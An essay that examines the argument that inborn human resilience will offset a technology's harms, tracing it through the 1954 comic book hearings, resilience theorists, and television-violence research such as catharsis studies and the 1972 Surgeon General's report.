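# The claim that natural human resilience will offset a technology's harms

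## What the argument says and where it comes from

The natural-resilience argument is the claim that an inborn human trait will offset a technology's harm without deliberate safeguards, such as rules, design changes, tests or support services. People have made the argument about television, factory machinery, social media and artificial intelligence, naming a different trait each time. The US Senate's 1954 hearings on comic books left an unusually full record of someone making the argument and someone else asking her how she knew it was true.

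American publishers were by then selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year, mostly to children, and roughly a quarter of them were crime or horror titles. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for part of the rise in juvenile delinquency. *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) recounts that most other experts disagreed with him. Much of the public still thought the link was obvious, and a Senate subcommittee had to decide whether legislation was needed.

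Lauretta Bender, who had run the children's ward at Bellevue Hospital in New York for twenty years, thought the worry about comics was misplaced. She said in the *Testimony of Dr. Lauretta Bender* that children "show a remarkable capacity to select from the comics material they need". In her view, they put down what frightened them and laughed at badly drawn gore. She thought a hostile child could in theory take an idea from a crime comic, but she did not know of one who had, and she guessed that a search of the whole country might find ten such children.

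The subcommittee's counsel pressed Bender. She had not seen the comics until one of the subcommittee's staff brought her some a few days earlier. She also sat on the advisory board of Superman's publisher for $150 a month, though she pointed out that one lecture paid as much and that she had published on comics before she had any tie to the industry. When she predicted that the horror titles would have a minimal effect, counsel suggested that she did not actually know, and the chairman interrupted before she could answer. She granted that children from homes with little support would find such stories disturbing, and said they ought to have a wise adult to talk to. Counsel said that many of them do not, and she agreed.

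In March 1955 the subcommittee largely decided against Bender, declaring that the country could not afford "the calculated risk" of selling such comics to children on a mass scale. It rejected government censorship and left regulation to the publishers, who had already adopted a strict code. But Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, notes that teenage aggression remained a serious problem after the comics were cleaned up, and points to later criticism of Wertham's research methods. Bender may well have been right about most children, but she had clinical experience and no measurements, and she was least sure about the children the senators had most reason to ask about.

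### The parts of the argument

Written out in full, the argument needs six things to be true:

1. The technology threatens some particular harm.
2. People have a trait, without anyone teaching it to them, that bears on that harm.
3. There is a mechanism by which the trait reduces the harm.
4. The trait is strong enough that little harm remains.
5. It works fast enough, before the damage sets in.
6. Enough people have it.

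Bender argued that children's capacity to select protected them from delinquency and fear, because a child could close the comic. She thought the same was true of radio and television, which a child can switch off, but not of the cinema. She had treated children in terrible panics after Walt Disney films in which a mother dies. So a trait that protects people from one technology may not protect them from another, even when the content is milder.

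Bender was confident that children's resilience was strong enough to withstand comics, which she considered a very small part of their experience. She gave ground on how many children were resilient, and her own three children, who had lost their father in a car accident, reacted very differently to frightening stories. She had to take the eldest screaming out of a Peter Rabbit puppet show, while the second watched crime stories for hours and the youngest wrote murder stories for her teacher. When the chairman asked whether she was talking about normal children, Bender told him there was no such thing. A day earlier, in the *Testimony of William M. Gaines*, Gaines, who published horror comics, had assured the senators that comics had never made a healthy, normal child worse.

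People who make the argument usually have decent evidence that humans are resilient, and often a believable explanation of how resilience works. But how strong that resilience is, how quickly it acts and how widely it applies have to be measured for the technology in question, and can't be inferred from a general fact about human nature. Even if the measurements show that only a small harm would remain, it doesn't quite follow that safeguards are unnecessary, because a cheap one can still be worth having.

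The claim that people will adapt fast enough is especially hard to support for AI. eWeek's *Google's Hassabis* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling humans "infinitely adaptable". His evidence is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering now cope with modern civilisation. He also says that AI may be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, the change from AI would take about a decade. The move from foraging to cities took thousands of years, so it is weak evidence of what people can do in ten. Hassabis added the condition "if we're given the time", which others tend to omit when they repeat the idea. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also appealed to society's adaptability in a 2025 essay. Once enough people repeat such an explanation of why a feared harm will need no action,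 it becomes a reassurance narrative, and listeners may accept it without asking which human trait it depends on.

### What people are born with, what they learn and what they build

The word "adaptable" covers several different things. A child who drops a frightening book is acting almost by reflex. When Bender asked her children how they could stand what they watched on television, they told her that it was not real, which is something a child has to learn. The publishers' code of 1954 was an institution, with rules, paid reviewers and a stamp of approval, and within about two months its administrator had demanded changes to 5,656 drawings.

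Bender had helped write an earlier code in the mid-1940s, which said that no character a child could identify with should suffer or inflict irreparable harm. So the psychiatrist who testified to children's natural capacity had also helped create a safeguard, and some of the comics she had watched children handle so well came from the publisher she advised.

These differences matter for any decision about a new technology. An inborn trait is present at the first exposure and takes no effort. Learning requires exposure, and people get hurt in the process. At Bellevue, children in home-made Superman capes jumped off radiators and bookcases and got bumps, which is a reasonable way to learn that one cannot fly, as long as the first jumps are from a low height. Institutions are slower still, since people must first notice a harm, agree about its cause and pay someone to deal with it. These changes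 in habits, skills, norms and institutions are usually called adaptation, and they take time and effort. Resilience is the capacity to keep functioning, or to recover, after a shock, and it may draw on inborn traits, learning and institutions.

People came to live with cars partly through driving tests, seat belts and drink-driving laws, so the history of the car is a poor reason to leave the next machine unregulated. A common mistake is to treat this kind of adaptation, which included laws, as proof of a natural resilience that makes laws unnecessary.

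### Resilience as a general doctrine

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the most careful case for relying on recovery. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, as when a regulator keeps a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", a definition quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his ideas. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

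His reason was that officials often know too little to prevent a harm. They must know what it will be, how likely it is and which remedy will not make matters worse. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, says these demands are often impossibly large. Resources spent on the wrong danger are also unavailable when a different one arises. The article cites Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income cuts risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. It also criticizes supporters of the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a serious threat without waiting for scientific certainty, for counting the harms of a technology while assuming that banning it causes none.

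Much of this is right, and anyone who proposes a safeguard should have an answer to it. But the resilience Wildavsky described depends on organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication, none of which people are born with. A rich country with good hospitals therefore has resilience that a poor country lacks. Some of the progress the article describes also came from anticipating harm. According to its figures, typhoid killed about 27 in every 100,000 Americans each year at the start of the twentieth century and almost none by 1980. Much of that decline came from cities filtering and chlorinating their water. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. People can learn from a harm only if they notice it, trace it to its cause and are still able to change course afterwards.

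Joel Garreau, a *Washington Post* journalist, gave the idea a more romantic form in his book *Radical Evolution* (2005). The chapter *Prevail* describes a future that is neither the heaven nor the hell that other forecasters expected from technology. Its starting principle is that humans "have an uncanny history of muddling through", and it adds that ordinary people rise to the occasion against terrible odds, as the British did against Nazi Germany. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the chapter's main spokesman for this view, argues that computing power may grow exponentially without its effects on human life doing the same, because people shape those effects in unpredictable ways. Garreau draws a comparison with the followers of Malthus, who expected industrial growth to end in starvation, when the problem turned out to be obesity.

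Garreau calls this a faith "in human cussedness" and admits that it is a hunch. A history of muddling through has an obvious weakness as evidence, because only those who survived could write it. *The Future of Humankind*, Scientific American's review of the book, also criticized Garreau for not drawing his scenarios carefully. This does some harm in the case of Prevail, which can mean either that people will cope whatever happens or that they will take control of a technology and steer it. The early signs Garreau lists fit the second meaning better. Researchers give up topics they think too dangerous, and countries slow or stop certain technologies, much as they avoided using nuclear weapons in the second half of the twentieth century. These are safeguards, so it is a mistake to treat Prevail as a reason to do without them.

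Lanier also worried that people's adaptability can itself harm them, which fits poorly with the optimistic reading. He told Garreau that when a person uses a computer, the person is the more flexible of the two. People arrange their finances to get a good rating from a crude credit-rating program and simplify their speech to suit an airline's booking system, and he thought this was making them stupider.

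Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst and critic of precautionary regulation, states the claim about human nature most plainly. His post *Technological Pessimism vs. Human Adaptation* (2011) includes the line "We adapt so much better than other creatures" and attributes technology panics to irrational fear and too little faith in human ingenuity. He has since developed the idea using the example of photography. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained in the *Harvard Law Review* that instantaneous photographs had invaded private life, but people soon got used to cameras and developed manners about where to point them. Thierer concedes that adapting can be miserable, that people lose things in the process, and that serious harms sometimes call for legal remedies. He argues against acting early because restrictions also do harm, by keeping people from making products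 and learning from experience.

Photography may not be a good example of natural resilience, because Americans got used to cameras partly by acquiring rights against the people who held them. Warren and Brandeis's complaint became a founding text of American privacy law. Given his concessions, Thierer's position is mostly about timing. He would let custom go first and bring in law later, where custom fails. That policy is defensible, but it is much weaker than the claim that human nature will take care of the problem.

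The critic Michael Sacasas objects in *10 Points of Unsolicited Advice for Tech Writers* that people getting used to a change "does not prove that the changes were inconsequential or benign". Thierer has quoted the remark and accepted it, but replies that the adaptation still happened and is worth studying, and that people may never agree on how to weigh what they lost. In another post, *Don't Worry, You'll Get Used To It*, Sacasas suggests that sound moral objections can fade until nobody remembers them, and that the technology has already changed the people who look back and find the old fears quaint.

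The car supports his point. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, who wrote on child-rearing, listed it with the telephone and the movies among novelties that had alarmed parents. People got used to the car, but in the Wildavskys' table of risks, motor accidents still kill about 15 in every 100,000 Americans each year, or more than 40,000 people.

### Why people discount alarm, and why evidence comes late

Defenders of new technology can cite a long list of false alarms, which helps their case a lot. A technology panic is a wave of public alarm that later looks out of proportion to the new technology that prompted it. The psychologist Orben describes a four-stage cycle that keeps producing these panics.

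Alarm about a technology starts when it spreads quickly, especially among the young, at a time when people are already anxious about something else. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Many people assume at this stage that technology drives society and affects everyone in the same way, so they blame the newest device for current problems.

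Politicians then take up the cause. Defending children against an industry wins headlines and is easier than dealing with inequality. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had confronted Gaines over a cover showing a severed head, became well known through the comics hearings and later ran for president. Politicians seldom answer the question themselves, and instead fund scientists to study it.

Scientists start almost from scratch with each new technology because the field has little theory that carries over from one to the next. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. Years pass before they distinguish between kinds of content or kinds of children.

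In the last stage, the researchers' results arrive too late to guide policy. A newer technology has caught the public's attention, and everybody moves on to it without settling the old question. In Orben's account, radio dropped out of the news because people had found something else to worry about, not because researchers had cleared it.

People who cite the list of past panics overestimate what it supports. It shows that public alarm is a poor measure of danger, but not that any particular technology was harmless. It also isn't evidence of resilience, because where the feared harm was never real, resilience had nothing to offset. To support the natural-resilience argument, a historical case needs a real harm, people who came through it well, and some reason to credit an inborn trait rather than a law or a change in the product.

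The delay also makes a technology harder to control. Orben takes this point from David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, society has rearranged itself around it and control has become slow, disruptive and expensive. In the early years, when a safeguard would be cheapest, neither side has good evidence, so a confident claim about human nature is easy to make and hard to refute. People also have psychological reasons for liking such a claim. Orben would rather see governments act early on partial evidence, keep watching and correct themselves than ban technologies until their makers prove them safe, which she thinks extreme.

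### Averages and comparison groups

Researchers who ask whether a technology harms children in general measure its average effect, meaning the average change across everyone exposed to it. Suppose 1,000 children start using a new device, and researchers score their distress from 0 to 100. Distress falls by 1 point for 950 of them and rises by 19 points for the other 50. The gains and losses cancel (950 × 1 = 50 × 19), so the average effect is zero. The 50 are a vulnerable minority, the part of a population in whom the protective trait is weak or absent. In a country with 10 million children, the same proportion would be half a million.

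Even the average effect is hard to measure by observing who uses a technology. Bender agreed that a child who reads crime comics day and night may well have something wrong already. Heavy readers would then seem troubled even if the comics had no effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the device to children at random. The two groups start out alike apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the device.

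A trial of the imaginary device would still find an average effect of zero. The spread of the scores would provide little evidence of harm either. If distress ordinarily has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 50 badly affected children would raise it only to about 15.6. To find these children, the researchers would have to guess beforehand what sets them apart, such as a recent bereavement, and compare bereaved children who got the device with bereaved children who did not.

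Researchers often can't run a randomised trial, since no government will choose at random which towns may have television. They then look for a natural experiment, a real event that happens to expose similar groups differently. Suppose one town gets television two years before its neighbour. Over those two years, youth offences rise from 20 to 26 per 1,000 teenagers in the first town and from 20 to 25 in the second. The second town's rise suggests that 5 of the first town's 6 extra offences per 1,000 would have happened without television, which leaves 1 to attribute to it. The method assumes that the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can check only partly, by looking at earlier years. It also needs a town that goes without the technology for a while. When a technology reaches nearly everyone within a few months, the comparison group disappears before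 researchers can set up a study.

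## Television: viewers release aggression and resist persuasion

Television, like comic books before it, went through the cycle of alarm that Orben describes, and it reached far more people. By the early 1970s, 96 per cent of American homes had a set, and the average set was on for more than six hours a day. Drama programmes contained about eight violent episodes an hour, according to *Television and Growing Up* (1972), by the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior.

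Some people who thought the alarm over television was exaggerated argued that watching violence releases aggression that viewers would otherwise take out on somebody. Others argued that viewers choose and interpret what they watch in ways that protect their existing habits and opinions. A violent programme should make its audience less aggressive if the first group is right, and change them little if the second is.

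### Catharsis

Psychologists call the discharge of aggression catharsis, a word Aristotle used for what a tragedy does to pity and fear. He probably meant refining those emotions, not getting rid of them, as *Catharsis and Media Violence* (Gentile, 2013) argues. The modern idea owes more to Sigmund Freud and to Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour. They thought of aggression as a drive that builds up even without provocation and must be released. On this view, a person can release it by hitting someone, by hitting a table or, according to supporters of catharsis, by watching other people fight and sharing their violence in imagination. He is then less likely to hurt anyone for a while. A. A. Brill, who introduced Freud's methods to the United States, recommended going to a prize fight once a month.

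Gentile objects that aggression doesn't behave like a drive. A person who doesn't eat gets hungrier and eventually dies, but most people live their whole lives without violence and don't become steadily more dangerous. This is a good objection to Lorenz, but someone who is already angry might still calm down while watching a violent film. Only an experiment can settle that, and even a fall in aggression would not prove that viewers had released pent-up aggression, because violent scenes might also make them anxious or guilty and remind them that hitting people is wrong.

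Seymour Feshbach and Robert Singer published the most thorough early test of catharsis in 1971. They studied adolescent and younger boys who lived in institutions, where adults could control what was on the television. For six weeks, some of the boys watched aggressive programmes and the others watched nonaggressive ones, while the investigators measured each boy's day-to-day aggression. In some comparisons, the boys who watched nonaggressive programmes were more aggressive, as catharsis predicts. The experiment had advantages over others of the time, most of which used a few minutes of film and measured behaviour in a laboratory game.

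The experiment's weakness was its comparison group. To give boys a nonviolent diet, the adults had to stop them watching action programmes, which many boys liked. These boys may have been more aggressive because they were angry at losing the programmes, not because they had lost an outlet for their aggression. William Wells repeated the experiment soon afterwards, and his preliminary results suggest that this problem was serious. Like Feshbach and Singer, he found more verbal aggression among the boys on the nonviolent diet, which he attributed to their annoyance at losing the action shows. But he found more physical aggression among the boys who watched the violent programmes, the reverse of the original result. Both differences appeared only in boys who had been more aggressive than average before the study began.

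Feshbach and Singer defended their work against a group led by the psychologist Robert Liebert, and Comstock, Rubinstein and Murray printed two rounds of the argument in *Television and Social Behavior*. Liebert's group asked in its opening paper whether the catharsis was "Fact or Artifact". Whichever side was right, one experiment with an awkward comparison group and a failed replication is poor evidence for telling parents that violent programmes are good for their sons.

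Feshbach also showed forty children aged 9 to 11 a six-minute film of a campus riot, telling half that it was a newsreel and half that a Hollywood studio had made it. Each child then played a guessing game in which they could punish an adult's mistakes with a noise and choose how loud it was. The children who thought the riot was fiction chose quieter noises than those who thought it was real, and also quieter noises than children who had seen no violent film. The Surgeon General's committee called the second difference rare support for catharsis or for the rival idea that violence makes viewers inhibited. Even if the result is sound, the protection depended on knowing that the violence was made up. Bender's children had learned this, but most children under six cannot reliably tell a television drama from real events.

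### Imitation and incitement

Most of the experimental evidence suggested that watching violence increases aggression rather than releasing it. By 1971 researchers had published about twenty experiments showing that children can copy aggression they see on a screen. In the best known, a child watched an adult hit a Bobo doll, a large inflatable figure that rights itself when punched, and then had a chance to do the same. About thirty more experiments studied incitement, in which viewers become more aggressive generally rather than copying a particular act.

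Liebert and Robert Baron, for example, showed 136 children three and a half minutes of either *The Untouchables*, a violent crime series, or a track race. They then told each child that another child was playing a game next door that involved turning a handle. Pressing one button would make the handle easier to turn, and pressing a second would make it painfully hot. The children who had watched *The Untouchables* held down the "hurt" button for longer, both at ages 5 and 6 and at ages 8 and 9. However, there was no child next door, and holding down a button that an experimenter has provided is quite different from starting a fight.

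Aletha Stein and Lynette Friedrich studied aggression in a more ordinary setting by observing 97 nursery-school children at play. Over four weeks, one group watched twelve episodes of Batman or Superman cartoons, another watched twelve episodes of a gentle programme about sharing and coping with frustration, and a third watched twelve neutral films about nature and travel. Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly in aggression. But among the children who had been aggressive at the start, those who saw the neutral films became considerably less aggressive, while those who saw the cartoons hardly changed.

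Catharsis should work best on people who are already angry, since they have the most aggression to release. *Reactions of Juvenile Delinquents to "Justified" and "Less Justified" Movie Violence* describes an experiment in which a confederate of the researchers insulted some of the boys before they watched a filmed prize fight. Insulted boys who had heard that the losing boxer was a callous exploiter then gave the confederate stronger electric shocks than boys who had seen no film. They seem to have thought the boxer deserved his beating and felt freer to retaliate against the confederate.

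A study of facial expressions is also hard to reconcile with catharsis. Paul Ekman and his colleagues filmed five- and six-year-olds as they watched violence on television, and the boys who looked happiest were afterwards the most willing to hurt another child. If enjoying the violence had released their aggression, they should have been less willing than the other boys. The study is weak evidence, though, because this part of it included only 15 boys and the girls showed no such pattern.

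Later researchers tested venting more directly. Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the experiments in the 1970s and concluded that nobody had confirmed catharsis. Aggression sometimes lowered people's heart rate or blood pressure, but it did not make them less aggressive afterwards. Gentile also describes experiments by the psychologist Brad Bushman. In one, people who had just been insulted sat quietly, hit a punching bag while thinking about getting fit, or hit it while thinking about the person who had insulted them. They were then given a chance to hurt that person. Those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive, and those who had thought about that person while punching were the most aggressive. In another experiment, the people who most enjoyed hitting the bag were the most aggressive afterwards.

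These experiments are strong evidence that hitting things doesn't release aggression, and somewhat weaker evidence that watching others do it doesn't either. Gentile goes further and says that neuroscience rules catharsis out, because repeating an experience strengthens the connections between brain cells, just as repeating a telephone number helps a person remember it. That argument seems too broad, because people also get used to things they see repeatedly and respond to them less. The experiments are therefore a better reason to reject catharsis.

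Many people nevertheless feel that violent entertainment does them good, and they may be partly right. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, asked regular players to complete a questionnaire before and after every gaming session for two weeks. Players were in a better mood after a session, and the more their mood improved, the more they believed that violent games reduce aggression. Their reported aggressive feelings did not explain the belief. Those feelings tended to be higher after violent games in the first of the two studies and were unrelated to the game's violence in the second. Players who say that a game helps them let off steam are probably describing a real improvement in mood and mistaking it for a drop in aggression. A viewer's sincere report that violent television calms him down is therefore weak evidence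 that it makes him less likely to act aggressively.

### Why violent films can coincide with less crime

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared cinema attendance in the United States with assaults on the same day. Studios release violent blockbusters on some weekends and not on others, which creates a kind of natural experiment. On days when more people saw violent films, the police recorded fewer assaults, a result that looks a lot like catharsis. The fall continued into the small hours, after the audience had gone home, and Dahl and DellaVigna found no rise over the following weeks to offset it.

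Part of the fall happened during the evening, while the audience was still in the cinema. Dahl and DellaVigna argue that violent films attract the young men who are most likely to get into fights, and a man in a cinema isn't drinking in a bar. He is also more sober at one in the morning than he would otherwise have been. So the reduction came from how these men spent the evening, and it doesn't require catharsis or any other change in their feelings.

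A film can even reduce assaults while making its audience more aggressive. Suppose 1,000 young men commit 10 assaults on a Saturday night if they go out drinking, 3 if they go to a comedy and 4 if they go to a violent film. If they go to the violent film instead of drinking, their city has 6 fewer assaults, even though the film's violence causes one assault that the comedy would not have. Laboratory experiments and crime figures can both be right, because the experiments compare the violent film with the comedy and the crime figures compare it with drinking.

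The explanation affects which policies the result can justify. If violent films reduced violence by releasing viewers' aggression, they would also do so on television at home. If they reduced it by keeping young men out of bars, a violent film watched at home with a case of beer won't have that effect, but a popular comedy or a football match might. Dahl and DellaVigna also measured only short-run effects, so their result doesn't show how ten years of violent programmes will affect a child.

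### The selective viewer

The sociologist Joseph Klapper gave the best-known account of viewers who resist what they watch. Klapper (1957) proposed in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* that broadcasts and newspapers usually work through other influences, which tend to keep people as they are. Researchers came to call this view limited effects. Early discussions of propaganda had assumed that a message would affect everyone in the same way, like an injection.

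The process starts with the viewer's own choices. A Republican tends to tune in to Republican speeches. When he does hear a Democrat, he may misunderstand the argument in a way that suits him, and later he remembers the parts he agreed with. Klapper compared these habits to "a kind of protective net" around the audience. Family, friends and colleagues add to the protection, because people mostly belong to groups that share their opinions and would suffer socially for changing their minds. In a study of the 1940 presidential campaign in Erie County, Ohio, voters who kept or strengthened their opinion outnumbered those who switched sides by about ten to one. In a study of the 1948 campaign in Elmira, New York, the ratio was about nine to one.

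Klapper described when viewers' resistance to persuasion fails. People are much easier to influence on new issues, about which they and their friends have no opinion yet. They are also easier to influence when their group breaks up. German soldiers in the Second World War ignored American propaganda while their units held together and began to listen once the units disintegrated. Viewers may also accept a fact because they don't notice that it bears on anything they care about.

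Klapper's account is less reassuring than people often think. Much of the protection he described comes from family and friends rather than an inborn trait, so isolated people have less of it. He also argued that the media reinforce people's existing tendencies, and he explicitly included delinquency among them. A programme that made peaceful children slightly more peaceful and violent children slightly more violent would fit his theory. He limited his discussion of persuasion to short campaigns, leaving out most advertising and the slow formation of values.

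By 1968 Klapper was director of social research at CBS, one of the three national television networks. In June of that year President Lyndon Johnson created the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence. In October the commission called Klapper to explain the research on violent programmes, and he told the commissioners he was more of an academic than "a corporate soul".

Klapper spent most of his statement attacking the experiments. The films were short clips, and the violence in the studies of children was largely rough play with toys designed for it. In the studies of adults, experimenters told people to give electric shocks and in some cases assured them that the shocks were harmless. In one experiment, angry men who had seen a violent film gave an average of 6.09 shocks, against 4.18 for angry men who had seen a nonviolent one. Klapper did not think a difference of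 about two shocks was much evidence about murder. He rejected the few experiments that favoured catharsis on the same grounds, and he called the general state of ignorance "abysmal". Asked for his personal opinion, he said that fictional violence was very unlikely to make anyone commit violence who would not have done so anyway, except for an occasional psychopath.

Leonard Berkowitz, who had run many of the experiments, testified next. He answered that the children who are most aggressive in daily life are also the most aggressive in the laboratory, and that training a child to hit a Bobo doll makes him more likely to hit his playmates. If so, the laboratory measures are related to real aggression, although they can't show how much of it television causes.

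W. Walter Menninger, a psychiatrist on the commission, saw a contradiction in the industry's position. Networks earned their money by assuring advertisers that television moves people to buy cars and cigarettes, yet they held that nobody knew whether it moves people to violence. Klapper replied that a toothpaste commercial nudges people from one brand to another but doesn't persuade anyone to start brushing. He argued that people lose nothing by switching brands and their friends don't care. Attitudes to religion, race or the duties of a citizen, he said, define who a person is, and television seldom shifts them. Judge Leon Higginbotham, who was chairing, disputed the claim that friends don't care: "That is not what they say in the advertisements."

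Klapper's distinction is reasonable, but Menninger had already noticed a problem with applying it to violence. People often hit each other on impulse and regret it later. A man who throws a punch in an argument usually hasn't changed his moral principles first, so their stability offers limited protection. His decision may be more like grabbing a brand off the shelf than converting to a new religion.

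### Television and votes

Economists have since found that television can also change the kind of attitude Klapper thought least likely to change. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied the spread of Fox News, a conservative channel launched in 1996. By the 2000 presidential election, some cable companies had added it and others had not, so similar towns differed in whether they could watch it. The Republican vote rose slightly more in towns that had the channel, and DellaVigna and Kaplan checked that these towns had not already been moving towards the Republicans. If viewers were as selective as Klapper thought, Fox would have attracted people who were already Republicans and had no effect on the vote.

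The effect was small, and most viewers evidently resisted or already agreed. But even if most people are hard to persuade, that is not enough protection when a small shift can decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found a slower effect in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019). In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels reached some Italian towns several years before others, partly because of where the transmitters and hills were. The channels showed films, game shows and other light entertainment, and almost no news. When Berlusconi entered politics in 1994, his party did better in the towns that had received his channels early, and kept an advantage there for several elections. Durante and his colleagues also found that people who had grown up with the channels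 did worse on cognitive tests and took less part in civic life, which may have made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple style of campaigning.

Klapper's protective net could hardly have stopped the Italian effect. Viewers on guard against political speeches have no reason to be on guard against a quiz show, and Klapper had suggested that people let through material that doesn't seem relevant to their opinions. The effect also took a decade to appear and involved children too young to have political opinions to protect. Much of Klapper's evidence on persuasion came from election campaigns and laboratory experiments, so it was a poor basis for predicting television's effects over a childhood. Whether people can also resist outright falsehoods is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes largely from the internet.

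### Acting before the proof is complete

The commissioners also had to decide what to recommend while the research was uncertain. Ambassador Patricia Harris asked Klapper whether they had to wait until something terrible happened. She thought that when the data were inadequate, officials should act on conventional wisdom and hope that later data would support it. Higginbotham said that neither Christopher Columbus nor the astronauts then preparing to land on the moon had proof that they would arrive safely, and asked why social scientists should need proof before taking action on television.

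Klapper agreed with them to a surprising extent. He said he had never argued against acting without proof. When research can't settle a policy, he said, one should do more research and take "common sense steps" in the meantime. He then read out part of a telegram that Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, had sent when the commission was formed. Stanton wrote that it might take a long time to establish whether fictional violence causes real violence, but that CBS executives would immediately meet producers and writers to discuss reducing the violence in programmes already in production.

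Conventional wisdom isn't a safe guide by itself, since much of the public had also come to believe that comic books caused delinquency. Stanton's step is easy to defend because CBS could undo it and would have lost only a few fist fights if research later showed that violent drama was harmless. General censorship would have required much better evidence, and Klapper warned that a medium with no violence at all would be so far from life that nobody could predict its effects.

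Menninger wanted to know how seriously the industry was looking for the evidence it said was missing. Klapper's research budget was a little over $200,000 a year, and he guessed that a proper programme of research on violence would cost at least $300,000. He had advised CBS not to run it alone, because critics tended to dismiss industry-funded studies. He admitted that CBS had given the subject priority only when the commission was formed, after two assassinations and several summers of riots. An organisation that benefits from uncertainty has little reason to resolve it quickly, even when its researchers are honest, as Klapper seems to have been.

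### The Surgeon General's inquiry

Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on communications, wanted a firmer answer. On 5 March 1969 he asked the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare to have the Surgeon General appoint a committee of experts. The committee was to establish, as scientifically as possible, what harm violent programmes do to children. The model was the Surgeon General's earlier committee on smoking. Like that committee, the new one would report on the facts and make no policy recommendations.

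The way the government chose the committee's members damaged it from the beginning. The Surgeon General's office drew up a list of 40 names from nominations by professional associations and broadcasters, but it let only the broadcasters remove names. In April it sent the list to the three networks and the National Association of Broadcasters and asked which people would be inappropriate for an impartial inquiry. The association and two of the networks objected to seven. The Surgeon General picked eleven members from the remaining 33 and added one from outside the list.

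Two of the twelve members worked for networks, Thomas Coffin for NBC and Klapper for CBS. A third, Gerhart Wiebe, was a university dean who had chaired a research committee on television and children that got about 95 per cent of its money from the industry. Most members did not know about the broadcasters' veto when they joined. In their final report, the members called the veto "a serious error" and wrote that no group should be able to declare candidates unacceptable. None of this proves that their conclusions were wrong. If anything, a committee chosen this way was likely to be lenient towards television, which makes the harm it did find more credible.

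More than fifty scientists took part in the research. Many of them surveyed young people about what they watched and how aggressively they behaved, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in perfect step (or −1 when one falls in perfect step as the other rises). Most were positive but low, between 0 and about 0.20, and a few reached 0.30 or slightly more.

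Suppose that half of all children watch a lot of violence and half watch little, and that teachers rate half of them as aggressive. If the correlation is 0.20, 60 per cent of the heavy viewers are rated aggressive, compared with 40 per cent of the light viewers. If it is 0.30, the figures are 65 and 35 per cent. Differences of that size would be worth worrying about if television caused them, even though the correlations sound negligible when squared to give the share of the variation in aggression that goes with variation in viewing, which is 4 per cent for 0.20 and 9 per cent for 0.30.

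The surveys could not establish that violent television made children aggressive. It might do so, but aggressive children might also like violent programmes, or something else, such as how parents treat a child, might produce both. The committee thought its data fitted the first and last of these explanations. Experiments avoid this problem, but they were artificial in the way Klapper complained about. The committee considered the surveys and experiments together and reached a "preliminary and tentative" conclusion that watching violence on television causes some aggression. It thought this happened only in children predisposed to be aggressive, and only in some circumstances.

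The committee did not know how many children were vulnerable. They might be "a small portion or a substantial proportion" of young viewers, and none of the experiments had used a representative sample of American children. The committee could not say that most children in the studies had become more aggressive, but that was no reason to stop worrying. After two years of work, nobody could tell Pastore whether the vulnerable minority was more like 2 per cent or 30 per cent of children, and the two would require quite different policies.

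The government released the report on 17 January 1972, and Pastore announced hearings on it, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *Surgeon General Report Cites Danger of TV Violence* recounts. At those hearings in March, the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, went further than the cautious text and told the senators that the evidence justified action. Congress passed no law limiting violence in programmes. In 1975 the networks agreed, under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission, to keep the early evening suitable for families, but a federal judge ruled the next year that this pressure had violated the First Amendment. In 1996 Congress required new television sets to contain the V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes by their rating. It is compatible with free speech, but it relies on parents, so it does least for children whose viewing nobody supervises.

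### How large is the effect?

Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect, and some doubt it exists. Much of the best evidence for it comes from a Canadian town that researchers called Notel, which got television later than its neighbours. They observed children in the playground before television arrived and again two years later, and did the same in two towns that already had it. In a group of 45 children, physical and verbal aggression rose in Notel but not in the other towns. *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, which the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2000, describes this as the best controlled study of its kind.

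The study is hard to reconcile with catharsis, which predicts that the arrival of televised violence would calm the children. It is less clear whether violent programs made them aggressive. One of the two comparison towns received only the Canadian public channel, while the other also received the more violent American ones, yet their children were about equally aggressive. A moderate amount of violence may be enough to have this effect, or the cause may be television itself, which takes up hours that children might have spent learning to get on with each other.

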